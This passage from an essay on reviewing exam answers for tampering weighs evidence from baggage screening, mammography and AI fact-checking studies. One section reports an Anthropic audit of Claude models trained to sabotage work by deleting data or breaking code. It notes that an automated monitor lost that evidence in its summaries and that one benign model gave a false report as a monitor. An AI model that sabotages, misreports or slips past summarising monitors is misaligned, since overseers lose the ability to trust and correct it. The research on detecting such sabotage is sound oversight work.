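Asking one person to do both jobs takes the fewest resources and catches some tampering. In *Inside the Fence*, Biros, George and Zmud (2008) studied decision-makers working with manipulated data. Classroom training did not help them notice the manipulation, but a warning about poor data quality did. Adding training just before the task improved detection but produced more false alarms. The best detectors found only 25% of the manipulated data.

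In that research, people who detected more manipulation were also more accurate on their main task, though they took longer over each problem, while those who raised more false alarms were less accurate. These are comparisons between better and worse detectors, so they don't isolate the warning's effect on the main task. Manipulated data lead to wrong decisions, so detecting them could improve overall accuracy even if the search made people slightly worse at handling clean data.

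With two passes, the reviewer commits to a verdict on the chemistry before looking for tampering. Knowing that a search is coming can still distract them. Students in Valdez and Bugg's experiments were distracted in the same way, slowing down on trials without a second task when these alternated with trials that had one. The reviewer should therefore grade the chemistry in a whole batch before searching any of it for tampering.

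The second pass will sometimes make the reviewer want to change a chemistry verdict. If the form keeps both versions instead of a single combined verdict, the supervisor can later count how many changes corrected a mistake and how many created one.

If the first reading takes 30 seconds per answer and the second takes 15, adding the second raises the time to mark 1,000 answers from 8.3 hours to 12.5. The second reading may not improve the chemistry verdicts much, since none of the code reviewers who took a second look for a vulnerability reported the ordinary bug.

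### Two reviewers

Dividing the jobs makes sense when the two searches need different skills, as in the luggage study, where people did worse when they looked for weapons and explosives at the same time. Breast screening has good data on what a second person adds, although both readers do the same job. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms, each read by two people who didn't know each other's decisions. The first readers called back 2,928 women for further tests, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers called back another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer.

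The second readers found cancers that the first had missed, but they called back about 6.5 women without cancer for each additional cancer they found, compared with about 3.8 per cancer for the first readers. A second tampering reviewer would probably also raise more false alarms for each real case found, because the first would already have found the easier cases.

In European breast screening, a third reader usually settles disagreements. According to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, this reduces callbacks and causes few cancers to be missed. With the exam answers, two different verdicts need not conflict, since an answer can be both correct and tampered with. A third person is needed only when the verdicts would lead to different actions, such as when one reviewer passes an answer and the other wants to withhold it.

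It is less clear how much hiding the first verdict helps. The same article cites research in which readers who could not see each other's decisions called back more women and found more cancers. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, however, second readers called back 4.73% of women when they could not see the first decision and 5.18% when they could. The first readers in the hidden cases also called back fewer women, by 0.26 percentage points, and hiding their decisions from the second readers could not have caused that. Subtracting this difference leaves a fall of 0.19 points. For tampering, hiding the verdict still seems safer, because a colleague's report of a trick would give the chemistry reviewer a strong reason for suspicion.

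Reviewers who read one answer at a time can't detect some kinds of tampering. Gaube and colleagues distinguish people who check single outputs as they appear from people who study a system's behaviour over days or weeks. Only the second group could notice a slant that shows up across hundreds of answers.

### A reviewer who looks only for sabotage

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has tested a reviewer whose only task was to look for sabotage. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code. They also included two benign versions. An automated tool put the models through simulated tasks and scored the records for misbehaviour. One researcher, who did not know which models were which, then had two hours to study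 the results and estimate the probability that each model was a saboteur.

The researcher classified all five models correctly, putting that probability above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. Even if the researcher had given both benign models nearly 50%, the Brier score would have been about 0.10, better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

The benign models make it possible to count false accusations, but two are too few to measure the rate. An auditor who wrongly accuses half of all benign models would still clear both of them a quarter of the time. The researcher had some doubts about the benign models, one of which gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. The saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did, so the result applies to the easier cases.

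On its own, the automated tool identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had almost always flagged the sabotage in individual records, but it lost that evidence when it summarised thousands of them, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the records with the highest scores. A supervisor who receives only an average suspicion score for each batch of answers could miss tampering in the same way.

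### Alerts, and what they should show

Alerts work best when people can believe them. In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) had 122 airport screeners examine X-ray images using explosives detectors of varying reliability. When a detector flagged 20% of harmless bags and only 30% of its alarms were correct, screeners ignored about half of the correct alarms for explosives that were hard to see.

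When tampering is rare, it is difficult to keep false alerts from outnumbering correct ones. If 1% of answers contain tampering and a program catches 80% of it, the program can flag no more than about 0.8% of clean answers for at least half of its alerts to be right. False alerts can also harm the main search. Airport screeners missed more knives when a detector marked the wrong part of the image than when it marked nothing.

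One solution is to keep alerts away from the main reviewer. *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* reports better detection when the machine's alarm determined what happened to a bag than when screeners judged the alarm on screen. The automatic method also produced slightly more false alarms overall. In the exam example, the program could send flagged answers straight to a tampering reviewer while the chemistry reviewer marks them as usual.

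If reviewers see an alert, its content matters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, examined this with honest errors instead of tampering. An AI checker and human reviewers judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The checker was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of the human reviewers was right 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, the humans were right 71.3% of the time and the checker 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

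The researchers then gave people different kinds of help with the hard sentences. Search results and quoted evidence raised individual reviewers' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the checker's verdict was right, and did not detectably lower it where the verdict was wrong. Adding the checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the checker was right but significantly lowered it where the checker was wrong. An alert about tampering should therefore probably include the evidence, such as "the question gives 0.5 moles and the answer uses 0.05", but not a verdict such as "85% likely to be tampering".

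With the evidence, the combined system reached 91.3%. Practice may explain part of that gain, because reviewers from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, reviewers without help brought the system to 90.3%. By then the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and seeing the checker's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were without help. A supervisor should therefore retest periodically whether the alerts still help.

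### What to tell reviewers

In the Google DeepMind protocol, reviewers rated each sentence as accurate, inaccurate, unsupported, disputed or not needing a source, or said they were unable to judge. Reviewers who had the AI's help saw several warnings that "the summary and evidence could be misleading", along with an assurance that quotations came directly from the web page. They still relied too much on the AI's verdicts. All of them saw the warnings, so the study can't show whether the warnings reduced this over-reliance.

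None of the ratings was for suspected manipulation, and Anthropic's auditor had no answers to mark, so neither protocol had one person record verdicts on both answers and manipulation. A supervisor who wants both has few examples to follow when writing the instruction and designing the form.

A general instruction might be "Someone may have altered some of these answers to mislead you." A specific one might be "Judge the chemistry first. Then compare every value with the question. In last month's checks, someone had changed a value in about one answer in 100." In the code-review experiment, a tailored checklist did not significantly improve on a general request, so the specific instruction may not catch more tampering. It should still take less attention away from the task itself, because it tells reviewers when to stop searching and the check it asks for also exposes honest mistakes.

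Telling reviewers the rate of tampering gives them a figure to use instead of a guess, though it is uncertain how far this would move their threshold. The supervisor should state a rate only if there is evidence for it. Reviewers soon stop noticing identical banners, so a reminder between batches, with a new example each time, is better than the same sentence above every answer.

The form can also change how often people object. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Half of them also had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. Each person checked ten figures, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which were wrong.

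People who had to supply a correction rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference was no longer significant after controlling for attitudes, demographics and time. The extra work seems to have made them less willing to reject figures, without making them better or worse at telling correct figures from incorrect ones.

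A supervisor who requires a written report for every suspicion of tampering should expect fewer accusations, both false and true. Asking for a one-line explanation with every verdict, whether the reviewer passes the answer or objects to it, would avoid making one choice more work than the other.

Beck and colleagues also found that people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, even though they rejected more of the correct figures. Scepticism helped in this test because more than half of the scored figures were wrong. It could lower accuracy where nearly all the work is sound.

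Knowledge also affected which errors people caught. They found 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the reporting rules. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of people made no difference. Telling or paying reviewers to try harder is unlikely to expose tampering that they don't know how to recognise.

### Planted test items

Airport screeners rarely see real threats, so airports show them fictional ones. In *threat image projection*, a computer adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. When a screener reports a suspected threat, the computer immediately shows whether it was planted. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the planted image; otherwise, staff search the bag. The computer also records the planted threats that screeners miss. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection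 for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this shows screeners threats more often, gives them regular feedback and measures their performance.

The measurements need a lot of data, and airports typically plant threats in 1% to 4% of bags. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport. About 100 planted threats per screener gave a score with a reliability of 0.7, provided the threats were hard enough for screeners to miss at least a tenth of them. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation between people's scores reflected real differences in skill. The scores also predicted who would catch testers carrying real prohibited items.

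Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person. The standard formula for longer tests is:

new reliability = k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Here r is the original reliability and k is how many times longer the new test is. If a 100-item test has a reliability of 0.7, reaching 0.8 takes about 171 items and reaching 0.9 takes about 386. An exam reviewer who marks 120 answers an hour, with 2% of them planted, would need about 71 hours to reach 0.8 and 161 hours to reach 0.9, so judging a reviewer on one week's planted items would be unfair.

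Planting targets can also improve detection. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search screens of letters for rare targets. In all four experiments, people found more of the real targets when the session also included planted ones. In the fourth, the share they found rose from 68.7% to 74.4%. Planting helped even without feedback, probably because it made targets seem more common. Feedback did seem to help people find the kind of target that they saw planted less often.

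False alarms did not rise, and Becker and colleagues suggest that people became better at finding targets, not just more willing to report them. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because if false alarms started at 1%, a lower threshold that explained the whole improvement would raise them only to about 1.6%, which is hard to detect. Eye tracking provides better support, because people looked first at letters that resembled the most frequently planted target.

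When Becker and colleagues planted only one of two possible targets, people got no better at finding the other. A supervisor who plants only changed numbers may therefore train reviewers to check numbers without helping them detect invented sources. The planted items should cover every kind of tampering the supervisor wants reviewers to catch.

Planted items can also look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 professional screeners and found that threats lying at an odd angle to the rest of the bag were easier to spot. About one planted image in six had this flaw. The researchers estimate that without it, screeners would have missed 12.8% of planted threats instead of 11.7%. The difference is small, but reviewers could similarly learn to recognise the style of whoever writes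 the planted answers.

Reviewers should also get accurate feedback on their results, including how often they objected to sound answers. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which summaries that exaggerated how many cancers people had missed made those people too ready to report cancer.

To measure that, the supervisor also has to plant untampered answers, some right and some wrong, that experts have already checked. Verdicts on these answers could show whether the instruction to watch for tampering makes reviewers judge the task less accurately. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 84% to 80% takes about 1,450 verdicts with the instruction and as many without it, and somewhat more because each reviewer gives many of them. If 2% of all answers are planted in this way, 20 reviewers working 40 hours would give 1,920 verdicts on them. A large team could get a useful result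 in a few weeks by randomly varying who receives the instruction.

### When the instruction is worth giving

A watch instruction pays when the tampering it catches is worth more than the false alarms, mistakes and time it adds. For each answer, that means:

p × ΔH × L > (1 − p) × ΔF × C + E + T

p is the share of answers that contain tampering, ΔH is the rise in the share of tampered answers that reviewers catch, and L is the loss from missing one. ΔF is the rise in the share of clean answers that reviewers wrongly report as tampered with, and C is the loss from each false report. E is the loss from any extra mistakes on the primary task, and T is the loss from the extra time.

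Suppose the instruction raises detection by 40 percentage points, about as much as asking reviewers to look for security flaws did in code review. Suppose it also raises false alarms by five points, without harming the primary task. A missed case costs 1,000 in the supervisor's currency, a false alarm costs 20, and the extra time costs 2 per answer.

| Answers tampered with | Gain per answer | Cost per answer | Result |
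|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.0 | 3.0 | Pays |
| 1% | 4.0 | 3.0 | Pays |
| 0.75% | 3.0 | 3.0 | Breaks even |
| 0.5% | 2.0 | 3.0 | Fails |
| 0.1% | 0.4 | 3.0 | Fails |

Harm to the primary task could easily change the result. At a 1% tampering rate, the instruction to watch for tampering has an advantage of 1.0 per answer. If a wrong chemistry verdict counts as a loss of 20, a five-point fall in accuracy would cancel that advantage. If it counts as a loss of 100, a one-point fall would be enough. The code-review experiments were far too small to rule out a fall of either size.

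Most of the loss in this example comes from reviewers' time, so it helps to search fewer answers for tampering. Suppose a program flags 80% of tampered answers and 2% of clean ones, and only flagged answers go to a tampering reviewer, who achieves the same 40-point improvement on them. If 1% of answers are tampered with, the reviewer checks about 28 in every 1,000. The gain is 3.2 per answer marked, and the loss from the reviewer's time and false alarms is less than 0.1, although the program also costs money.

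Only about 29% of those alerts would be right, close to the level at which airport screeners ignored half of the true alarms on difficult targets. Even if the tampering reviewer ignored half of them too, this arrangement would have a net gain of about 1.5 per answer, compared with 1.0 for telling every reviewer to watch for tampering. If no alerts were ignored, it would still have a net gain at a tampering rate of 0.1%, where a general instruction loses more than seven times what it gains.
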